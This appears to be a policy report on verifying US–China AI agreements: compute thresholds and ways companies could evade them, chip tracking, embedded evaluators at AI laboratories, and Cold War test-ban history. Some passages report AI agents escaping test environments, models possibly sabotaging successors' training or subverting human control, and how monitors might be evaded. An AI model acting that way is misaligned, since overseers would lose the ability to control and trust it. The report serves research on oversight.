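*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the number of companies that make AI chips with the number that make each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that coordinates nuclear exports. Each item on the list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

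*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could establish where chips are. They could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. This needs no new technology, but the host government has to let the inspectors in.

Alternatively, a chip could prove its location remotely by answering signals from servers around the world. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. The chip signs each reply with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else, so the method probably requires chips that resist tampering better than present ones. The advantage is that a government would reveal only roughly where its chips are.

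Scher and Thiergart advise governments to track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. However, factories have already shipped many chips, and a first count of these would depend partly on their owners' reports. A full count in China would also reveal any chips that companies had obtained despite American export controls, so Beijing would probably want Washington to promise not to use the count to enforce those controls.

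### Training runs and a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP

Belfield proposes that companies notify their government before any training run above a compute threshold. Regulators could later also ask for a risk assessment, and eventually require advance approval. In 2024 he identified 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny, and no one had yet carried out a larger run. The figure appeared in a Biden executive order that Trump revoked in 2025, and California's law on frontier models still uses it.

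Suppose two governments agreed to declare to each other every run of at least 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, which is roughly 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum. The run would need

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds.

This is about 2.9 million chip-days. A company could use 29,000 chips for 100 days or 14,500 for 200 days.

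| How the company trains the model | Compute | Chips needed for 100 days | Declaration required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At one site | 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | Yes |
| At four sites, if the rule applies to each model | 10²⁶ FLOP in total | 7,200 at each site | Yes |
| At four sites, if the rule applies to each site | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at each site | 7,200 at each site | No |
| At one site, with algorithms that need a third of the compute | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 9,600 | No |
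| At four sites, with the same better algorithms | 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at each site | 2,400 at each site | No |

Dividing the run among four sites doesn't reduce the total compute, and the sites would lose some time exchanging data. A rule that applies to each model therefore still covers the run, but inspectors would have to discover that four medium-sized data centres were working on the same model. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with as few as 5,000 chips could take part in a large run together. Six such sites would be enough for this run. An agreement might therefore have to cover many more buildings than the few where companies now train their largest models.

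Better algorithms are a harder problem because the company breaks no rule. If a model of the same ability needs only a third of the compute, the threshold would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to keep covering it. Belfield instead expects the threshold to rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems. A government worried about a particular ability, such as help with biological weapons, would want to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, while one that mainly wants notice of its rival's most advanced work would want to raise it. The parties would have to agree on the threshold's purpose before they could agree on how to update it.

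A company could also understate its training compute, because inspectors can count chips and days but not operations. If it used 29,000 chips for 100 days but claimed to get only 2.5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second from each, its reported total would be about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the threshold for declaring the run. The governments could write the threshold in chip-days instead, but they would need a conversion rate for every new type of chip.

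Auditors could look for undeclared runs using a method called compute accounting. A data centre would record everything its chips did, and auditors would repeat a sample of the work to check the record. They would then work out whether the unexplained chip time was enough for a violation. Over 100 days, a site with 29,000 chips has 2.9 million chip-days to explain. If auditors can confirm 2.7 million, the remaining 200,000 would allow a run of only about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But fifteen such sites would together have enough unexplained time for a run above the threshold, so the unexplained time would have to be added up across the whole country.

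Another method would limit what chips can do, and inspectors would not need to examine the computations. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry a model's answers to users but not the much larger volume of data that groups must exchange to train a model together. Inspectors would need physical access to the cables but not access to the company's code.

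None of these methods covers progress that doesn't come from more compute. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. A government that watched only for larger training runs could have missed this speedup.

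### Six layers of verification

The most detailed proposal for combining methods is in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed. Under this proposal, verifiers must check that a country's declared work is what the country claims it is, and that the country has no large undeclared work in either known or hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues propose six sources of evidence, which they call layers.

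| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | A verifier may not trust the chip's maker | Some features are common, but secure versions need research and perhaps new chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined intercept data passing between chips | Analysts cannot yet match this data reliably to a declared task | Some versions would fit existing chips; the strongest need new hardware around them |
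| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how hard the chips worked, and verifiers repeat part of the declared work | Someone could design the declared work to mislead them | Needs research, sensors and a computing facility that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | A small, loyal group may keep quiet | Could start soon |
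| Staff interviews | Verifiers question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Each state collects its own information | Third parties cannot easily check the findings | Already in use |

Physical inspections and the three methods that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. The three methods that rely on equipment could be more precise, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade them until substantial research has been done. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about one type of device, a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and can save snapshots of its memory. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test a version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. They thought most of the other methods in their report would need years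 of development.

Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent, which would make them more effective in combination. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had a 40 per cent chance of exposing a secret training run, and their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 78 per cent. But the three are probably less independent than in this calculation, because a small team of trusted engineers would produce fewer whistleblowers, give inspectors fewer people to interview and leave less for a foreign agency to intercept. Evidence from equipment would not depend on staff loyalty in the same way, which is a good reason to develop it even though the methods that rely on people are available sooner.

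The proposal also has a limit that better technology wouldn't remove. Baker and colleagues point out that even if verifiers could prove that a run stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP, this would not show whether the rule itself reduced the danger. Finding that out requires someone to examine the model.

### Unreleased models and embedded evaluators

Companies use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, adds that a model might interfere with the training of its successor, and that outsiders who see only the final version cannot judge how well a company supervises its models.

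On September 12, 2026, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators as a remedy. These are outsiders with continuing access inside a laboratory. The China technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that the evaluators would have the same access as employees while a model was in development and could check whether it had crossed agreed risk thresholds. Certain dangerous abilities would trigger further checks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access."

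Anthropic has since given METR roughly what Amodei described. By October 15, six METR employees had company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risk, but it can remove narrowly defined details, and METR can object publicly. Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has a narrower task and needs approval to publish.

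Anthropic's choice of Accenture is more questionable. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they examine. Yet Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

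An earlier METR review, separate from the new scheme, best shows what outsiders can learn inside a company. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR spent about 11 weeks on internal data and staff interviews. METR learned of three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. Employees who used the most capable one informally estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as without AI.

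METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated how quickly development was accelerating. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A foreign government that tested only public models could not have learned this.

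Such a government would also have had to accept METR's conclusions largely on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Washington would presumably object to sending them to Beijing for the same reasons.

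OpenAI has taken a more limited step, a pilot with four organisations that it announced on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert human control during training, testing or internal use, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers but will also publish findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

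The fourth organisation, Transluce, will review OpenAI's tests for deception and related behaviour over six weeks from early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff will work with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they may not publish results about such models, which are the ones another government would most want. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

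Other researchers doubt that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher OpenAI had dismissed, accused it of quietly abandoning the promise.

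Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but agrees that it falls short of the promise. He quotes a condition that bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction would matter a great deal to a foreign reader, but Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, so the reader would at least know that a gap existed.

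Both programmes are voluntary, and each company chooses its own evaluators. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that access will achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. An international agreement faces a further difficulty because evaluators publish their reports rather than report to a government. The US government may therefore know little more about these models than the Chinese government can read online, which would leave it with little to share under an agreement.

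### Models in public use and China's rules

China has stronger legal powers over public AI services than over laboratories. Its Interim Measures for Generative AI Services bind any company that offers one to the public in mainland China. Zhao explains that some companies must complete a security assessment and file with regulators before launch. After launch, they must control content, protect users and label AI output. The measures also govern how companies handle training data, and regulators can inspect that data and the algorithms.

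The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, voluntary guidance issued by the Chinese standards committee TC260, lists the dangers that most concern supporters of international monitoring: models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or escape from test environments. It recommends that developers check safety during training, but it gives no outside evaluator a right to observe that training.

As a result, regulators have the most power when a model reaches the public. A Chinese company that trained a powerful model only for its own researchers might not have to file anything under the Interim Measures. Zhao also doubts that publishing a model's parameters, which is how Chinese developers release most of their models, clearly counts as providing a service. Beijing could tell Washington which public services had passed an assessment, but it may have no routine source of information about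 the models that METR's reports on Anthropic suggest are most important.

Outside evaluators have seen more inside leading American laboratories than China's public rules provide for, but only because the companies agreed. If a company withdrew its consent, the US government would have no simple way to replace the evaluators. The White House Accord of September 2026, in which companies promised independent assessments, is also voluntary.

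A list of approved models is useful to either government only if companies run the models on it. A company could pass an assessment with one model and then use another to answer the public, and users might not notice. Anthropic has built a prototype called FlashProve to address this, with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), a provider publishes a digital fingerprint of a model's parameters and attaches a mathematical proof to each answer. Anyone with the fingerprint, the question and the answer can check the proof without seeing the parameters.

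Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the proofs take 72 to 94 times as much chip time as an ordinary answer. But a regulator would not need to check every answer. If a company secretly used another model for 1 per cent of requests, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. At FlashProve's reported speed of 110 tokens a second, a single H100 could produce proofs for 300 requests of 1,024 tokens each in about 47 minutes, and a checker would then need about 85 minutes to verify them. Sampling works only if the company has to commit to its answers before it learns which ones the regulator will choose.

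The prototype is not ready for such a task. It cannot handle more than 1,024 tokens (several hundred words), and it works with only one type of model. Its proofs also cover a simplified way of running the model that gives the same answer every time, whereas commercial services usually include some randomness. Even a finished version would cover only the answers a company submitted for checking, so it could not show that the company had no other model running elsewhere.

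### What would make monitoring joint

A government could do all of this on its own. Monitoring becomes joint when a second government receives the results, helps to produce them or sends its own people, and each of these requires more of the host country.

The least demanding option is common reporting by national bodies. Each government would collect information from its own companies and send the other an agreed form every few months. The form might list the number of training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the tests each company carried out, and whether any model had crossed a risk threshold. No foreigner would enter a data centre, and neither government could check whether the other's form was complete. Each government would still need the legal power to collect the information. The United States would have to pass a law or obtain standing consent from its companies, and China would have to extend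 its rules from public services to internal models.

Belfield envisages a shared secretariat, an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would align national rules and monitor compliance. Its staff could receive fuller reports than governments exchanged with each other, query figures that did not match, and run a secure computing facility to repeat samples of declared work. This would require more of member governments than exchanging reports, because they would have to fund the agency, give confidential data to people they do not control, and accept that these people might report against them. Belfield expects the agency to grow out of the network of safety institutes, which would be awkward for China because it does not belong to the network.

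Foreign inspectors would provide the strongest evidence. They could count chips, maintain cameras and sensors, and interview staff without waiting for new hardware. The host government would need a law letting them onto private property and would have to decide how much notice they must give and which rooms they could enter. The United States and the Soviet Union spent years on similar questions while negotiating a complete nuclear test ban, and they still had not agreed on the number of visits when they settled for a partial ban in 1963. Counting chips alone would be less intrusive, because inspectors could do it without seeing a company's code or models. Belfield still leaves trial inspections until the last of the five phases in his plan for an agency, after countries have tested models together and agreed on common safeguards.

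## Exchanges of scientists

Inspectors can check what a country has declared, but scientists who work alongside foreign counterparts can learn things that no declaration covers, such as how carefully the other side tests its models and which problems it has not solved. Scientist exchanges take four main forms.

| Form | What a government can learn | How it reaches the government | Main weakness |
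|---|---|---|---|
| Private expert meetings | New ideas, and how the other side's experts think | Participants publish a statement or brief officials they know | Officials can ignore it |
| Official technical working groups | Findings both sides accept, and a record of where they differ | The group reports to negotiators | Governments can tell their experts what to say |
| Secondments between institutes | How a foreign institute works from day to day | Staff return home and use what they learned | Institutes rarely admit a rival's staff |
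| Joint research | Data and equipment that both sides have tried out | Teams publish results or hand them to negotiators | The work may help a rival's weapons or AI programme |

### The Geneva Conference of Experts, 1958

In an early official working group set up by the nuclear powers, scientists from East and West met in Geneva on July 1, 1958, to study whether instruments could detect violations of a nuclear test ban. Richards and Zavales explain in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (1996) that the two sides came with different purposes. The Soviet government assumed a treaty would follow and included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, in its delegation. The American government wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible, so it sent physicists and three fairly junior State Department observers. MacCarthy and Schonander describe a similar mismatch at the 2024 Geneva meeting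 on AI.

The scientists disagreed about how many monitoring posts a ban would need. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of underground events of one kiloton or more would take about 650. The head of the British delegation, William Penney, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismographs, and ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining 10 per cent, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 events a year and the American side at 100.

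Both sides agreed to recommend a network based on Penney's plan, and the conference closed on August 21. Eisenhower responded the next day by proposing that formal negotiations begin in October and making the offer that led to the testing moratorium.

But the experts had data from only one contained underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test. In January 1959 American negotiators reported that, based on newer tests, the network would reliably identify explosions only above about 20 kilotons, not five. The Soviet delegates refused to consider the new data because the seismographs differed from those the conference had specified.

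A second working group met late that year. The American physicists Hans Bethe and Albert Latter presented a theory that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity could make its seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. Bethe later recalled that the Russians seemed stunned that Americans thought them capable of cheating on such a scale. The group could not agree on a joint statement, so it attached separate Soviet, British and American views to its report.

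The American pessimism proved wrong. In 1959 an Air Force seismologist told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look the same as a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true number was close to zero. Richards and Zavales conclude that the 1958 network would have worked far better than its designers expected.

The dispute did at least lead the US government to pay for better seismology. Federal funding for the field had been about $0.7 million a year. A government panel recommended about $18 million a year for improvements, and the government provided funding on that scale.

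### The Group of Scientific Experts, 1976 to 1996

The 1958 experts went home after seven weeks, leaving no standing group to revise their findings when new data arrived. Two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, similarly concluded from a 1973 expert meeting that occasional meetings would produce nothing concrete, according to *The GSE Story*, a history by one of the Italian participants (Console, 2025).

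On July 22, 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up an ad hoc Group of Scientific Experts, and later renewed the group's mandate more than once. Its members came from NATO, the Warsaw Pact and neutral countries, and a Chinese expert had joined by 1986. The group had to specify a worldwide network of seismic stations, the links between them and the centres that would analyse their data, but it did not have to decide whether governments should ban nuclear tests.

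The group divided its data into two levels. Each station would routinely send a short summary of every signal, including its arrival time and strength. It would send the full recording only on request, for events of particular interest. AI safety institutes could similarly exchange scores routinely and full test logs only when their results differ.

The experts ran three global tests of the system. In 1984 they exchanged mainly summaries, over the telegraph network that weather services used. In 1991 they added full recordings and analysed the data at centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and the Washington area. The third test began in January 1995 with a prototype of a single international data centre.

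After its sessions, the group sent progress reports directly to governments at the Conference on Disarmament (1991). When governments finally began to negotiate a comprehensive ban in 1994, negotiators had to take the group's work into account under their mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces. The 1996 treaty provides for 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, fairly close to the 58 and 93 that the group had planned for its third test.

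The group probably made the treaty easier to write, but it did not persuade governments to negotiate one. It worked for almost 18 years before they were ready, and the treaty has still not entered into force. Daley sees the group as evidence that joint technical testing can come before political agreement. But he notes that it worked within established arms control institutions, and that an AI equivalent could not take decades. He recommends short cycles of work that participants can revise, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises or parallel national ones.

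### One exchange that reached a treaty and one that did not

The clearest example of a scientific exchange leading to a government decision began in 1987. The United States had still not ratified the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, because American officials doubted they could measure the size of Soviet tests accurately enough.

Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield Y, in kilotons, from its seismic magnitude m, but the relation depends on the local rock. Richards and Zavales cite these formulas for the two countries' main test sites:

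Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

The second formula gives a magnitude of about 6.08 for a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons. An analyst who used the Nevada formula would estimate the yield at about 470 kilotons, three times the limit. American analysts allowed for some of this difference but disagreed about how much, so they could interpret the same recording as evidence of either cheating or compliance.

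In 1987 scientists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories came to Geneva to help the diplomats, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*. The United States wanted to use CORRTEX, a verification method that measures the shock wave with a cable buried near the bomb. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported that the two governments had failed to agree on a method that September. In December they decided to test the competing methods on real explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at each other's test sites.

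Soviet and American technicians had been working together in Nevada since April 1988 (Los Angeles Times, *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*). The first explosion of the Joint Verification Experiment took place there on August 17. A White House statement that day announced that the second would follow at Semipalatinsk in September (Reagan Library, 1988). The experiment allowed the governments to agree on verification rules, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.

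van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, find that the renegotiation of these rules also changed attitudes about Soviet compliance. It had little effect on testing itself, because both countries had observed the limit since 1977.

The Pugwash conferences were organized privately. The physicist Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called in 1955 for scientists from both blocs to discuss nuclear weapons, and about thirty met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, credits the conferences with influencing the 1963 test ban and several later treaties, but doesn't explain how they did so.

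At a Pugwash conference in London in 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested placing sealed automatic seismographs, nicknamed "black boxes", inside each country. In November the Soviet government officially proposed the boxes as a replacement for inspections on its territory. Western governments would accept them only in addition to inspections.

American and Soviet officials discussed possible locations for the boxes and exchanged data on background noise. When their talks ended in January 1963, the United States thought seven boxes might be enough, while the Soviet Union was willing to accept three. They were deadlocked over the number of inspections at the same two figures. The treaty they signed that summer did not cover underground tests, so it required neither boxes nor inspections.

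The scientists had a workable method in both 1962 and 1987. The governments wanted one in 1987 because a signed treaty depended on it, but in 1962 they had not decided what the method was for, and the scientists could not make that decision for them.

### The weapons laboratories in Russia and China

The 1988 experiment also gave American and Soviet weapons laboratories their first chance to work together, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, the directors of American and Russian laboratories visited each other's sites, and their staff went on to improve the protection of Russian nuclear material. Both governments feared theft of the material, so officials could easily defend the work.

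The programme with China began when Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, asked the Department of Energy in July 1994 to establish scientific contacts (Prindle, 1998, *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*). The exchanges ran from 1995 to 1998, and their topics included technical ways to carry out and verify arms control treaties.

The US government ended the exchanges between American and Chinese weapons scientists after a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox made allegations about Chinese espionage in 1999. The committee's report suggested that the scientists had been meeting without proper control. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, a defence of the exchanges, says that elaborate controls were in place from the start. It calls the suspension a setback to arms control with China, just as the work was beginning to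 produce results.

Hecker (2026), who spent many years in the American nuclear weapons complex, disputes the common view that China's weapons programme succeeded mainly through theft. Both defences come from people close to such work, who are not neutral. But what China stole and whether these exchanges helped it steal are separate questions, and the committee's allegations ended the exchange programme before anyone had settled either.

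The FBI's espionage case against Wen Ho Lee, a former Los Alamos physicist, collapsed in 2000. Fourteen years later, the physicist Hui Zhang was still arguing that U.S.-China nuclear security exchanges should resume with less sensitive subjects, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). *Technical cooperation on nuclear security between the United States and China* (2011) describes joint work to secure nuclear and radiological material, which continued under a separate agreement on peaceful technology.

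### Unofficial talks on AI

The nearest AI counterpart to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading Chinese and Western researchers. Their organiser, the Safe AI Forum, has held five sessions since October 2023, in Ditchley Park, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay.

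In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, deceiving its creators, and helping people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

The Venice statement that autumn was more detailed. It proposed that an international body bring safety authorities together, that developers show their own governments that a model will not cross a red line, and that independent research funds eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development. Gardels considers the statement historic, though he co-founded the institute that hosted the meeting.

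No government has created funds on that scale. The statement also called for independent auditors with access to developers' staff, systems and records, and two years later Anthropic gave METR access of this kind. This is weak evidence that the statement had an influence, because many other researchers had called for the same thing.

The dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University is older and deals with AI in national security. It began in October 2019 and has held 12 rounds, funded by private foundations rather than either government. Its main product is a glossary of American and Chinese definitions, published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026. A shared vocabulary would help officials, who have still not published a common definition of an AI incident. However, China Focus points out that there is no procedure for bringing the glossary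 into the work of NIST, the American standards institute.

Concordia AI counts 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West, according to Kimmel. In spring 2024, it had counted eight between China and the United States since 2022, only two of which focused on frontier AI safety. Sandia National Laboratories found that most participants came from foreign policy or the military, and that too few were engineers or company staff. Such groups can prepare officials for negotiations, but they may overlook technical problems like those that disrupted the 1958 plan.

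China Focus finds that the researchers who attend these talks and the security analysts who brief Congress mostly work in separate circles. It recommends that governments appoint people to pass results to standards bodies, hire participants, and arrange regular briefings. Kimmel suggests the simpler step of inviting public comments on AI, as Washington did when it planned a trade board with China in 2026.

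Hiring may be the most dependable of these routes, because an employee can apply what she knows without waiting for someone to read a report. Jade Leung worked at an Oxford research centre on AI governance and at OpenAI before she became chief technology officer of the British safety institute. Secondments can do the same for a shorter period. When the American and British institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together, they also planned to explore staff exchanges. They have published much more about joint tests than about secondments. No secondment between American and Chinese AI institutes is publicly known.

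Joint research is much more common. American and Chinese scientists write more papers together than scientists from any other two countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

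In December 2024 the United States and China renewed their 1979 science and technology agreement for five years, but limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies such as AI. American university researchers can still study AI safety with Chinese colleagues, but the two governments can't readily use the agreement to set up a joint AI laboratory.

### Which research rivals can share

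Before sharing safety research, a government has to consider whether the work would also make models more capable. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, made chatbots safer but also much more useful.

To illustrate the balance a government should look for, Sheehan describes a hypothetical technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. No one can yet measure safety on a single scale, but the example is useful because it shows how a technique can be worth sharing even when it gives a rival some benefit.

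The calculation also depends on how people use the safer model. Suppose "25 per cent safer" means a quarter fewer accidents per task. If the model's owner responds by using it for twice as many tasks, accidents rise by half (0.75 × 2 = 1.5). Total accidents fall only if use grows by less than a third. Bucknall and colleagues warn more generally that safety research can make a system more suitable for deployment.

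They identify three other risks. Cooperation could help one rival more than the other, reveal secrets about other technologies, or give a partner an opportunity for sabotage. They then assess four areas of research for all four risks.

| Area | Why rivals might share it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | They check claims about a model or data centre and usually do not improve the model | A partner could hide a flaw that lets it cheat later; inspectors could learn about a data centre's security |
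| Protocols, such as safety frameworks and incident definitions | They mostly write down what both sides already know | A government could push for standards that favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure, such as test software and shared chips | Common tools make results easier to compare | A partner could use the chips for other work or tamper with the software |
| Evaluation methods | Each side can understand and use the other's results | Ways of getting the best from a model can improve it; weapons and cyber tests can reveal secrets |

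Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols the easier areas. Evaluation methods are harder to share because developers can put a tester's techniques, such as telling a model to "think step by step", into their own products. They suggest developing verification tools in public and paying outsiders to find weaknesses, to reduce the risk of a hidden flaw.

Their ranking covers only the risks of cooperation, because they did not study its benefits. Protocols may be safe to share partly because they contain little that is new. The ranking also dates from 2025, before AI agents broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026. Tests of the systems that supervise agents now look like a good subject for joint work. Bucknall and colleagues think such tests carry less risk than direct tests of models, though a detailed description of a supervision system could help an attacker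 get round it.

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing how the weapons worked. AI safety methods are often part of a model's training, so a developer may find them harder to share without revealing its secrets.

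American and Chinese scientists could learn from each other. Sheehan observes that research on frontier AI safety is more established in the United States, but that China has more experience of registering models, carrying out legally required tests on them and labelling AI-generated content. An exchange in which Americans only taught would be harder to defend in Congress.

### Visas, export rules and pressure on scientists

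Even researchers with a harmless project face rules that governments wrote for other purposes. Academics who work with a rival country's scientists usually have to consider their partners' military links and check both sanctions lists and the American list of export-controlled goods and technology. Bucknall and colleagues find that few of these checks address risks specific to AI.

American rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models would presumably have covered a British scientist on secondment to CAISI. Published research is generally exempt from export controls, which is another reason to begin with open work.

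Travel between the United States and China is difficult in both directions. A 2020 American proclamation barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military from entering the country. In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Organisers can hold meetings in other countries instead. In 2025, 88 researchers from 11 countries signed a statement on AI safety research priorities after a conference in Singapore, which both Chinese and Western scientists could attend.

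Security clearances are a greater obstacle to official exchanges. Tests of whether an AI model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks may use secret material, and a government will rarely clear a rival's citizen to see it. Daley proposes having a panel that both sides trust examine the sensitive details of verification methods and release only its conclusions and their range of uncertainty.

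Governments can also keep their own scientists from meeting foreign ones. During the test-ban negotiations in Moscow in July 1963, the Americans tried to arrange for Frank Press, the only seismologist in their delegation, to meet his Soviet colleagues, but heard that all of them were out of town or otherwise unavailable.

Western researchers have similar doubts about Chinese participants today, because they can't always tell whether a colleague is giving a personal opinion or the government's. China's AI safety network, founded in February 2025, includes two bodies with direct government ties. China Focus notes that closeness to the state also gives Chinese researchers more influence on policy at home. An American who wants to get an idea to Beijing may therefore do better with a well-connected colleague than with an independent one.

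Scientists with ties to both countries are under pressure from both. The historian Zuoyue Wang describes the role that American-educated Chinese scientists, some of whom returned to China while others stayed in the United States, played in Cold War discussions of arms control. Scientists like these can explain each side's thinking to the other, but they are also the first to come under suspicion when relations worsen. The laboratory exchanges did not resume after the case against Wen Ho Lee failed, and a similar accusation against an AI researcher could end a joint project long before a court reached a verdict.

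## The conflict between checking compliance and keeping secrets

An inspector who enters a data centre to count chips can also see how the operators cool them, how many guards are on duty and which other customers use the building. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this problem explains why governments so seldom agree to limit their weapons. If two rivals both arm and neither gains an advantage, both would be better off agreeing to spend less. A government could remove its rival's fear of cheating, the usual explanation for the lack of such agreements, by letting the rival look wherever it wanted. The paper argues that governments refuse because access sufficient to show compliance may also expose weaknesses that the rival could exploit in a war or an arms race.

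### The condition for a deal

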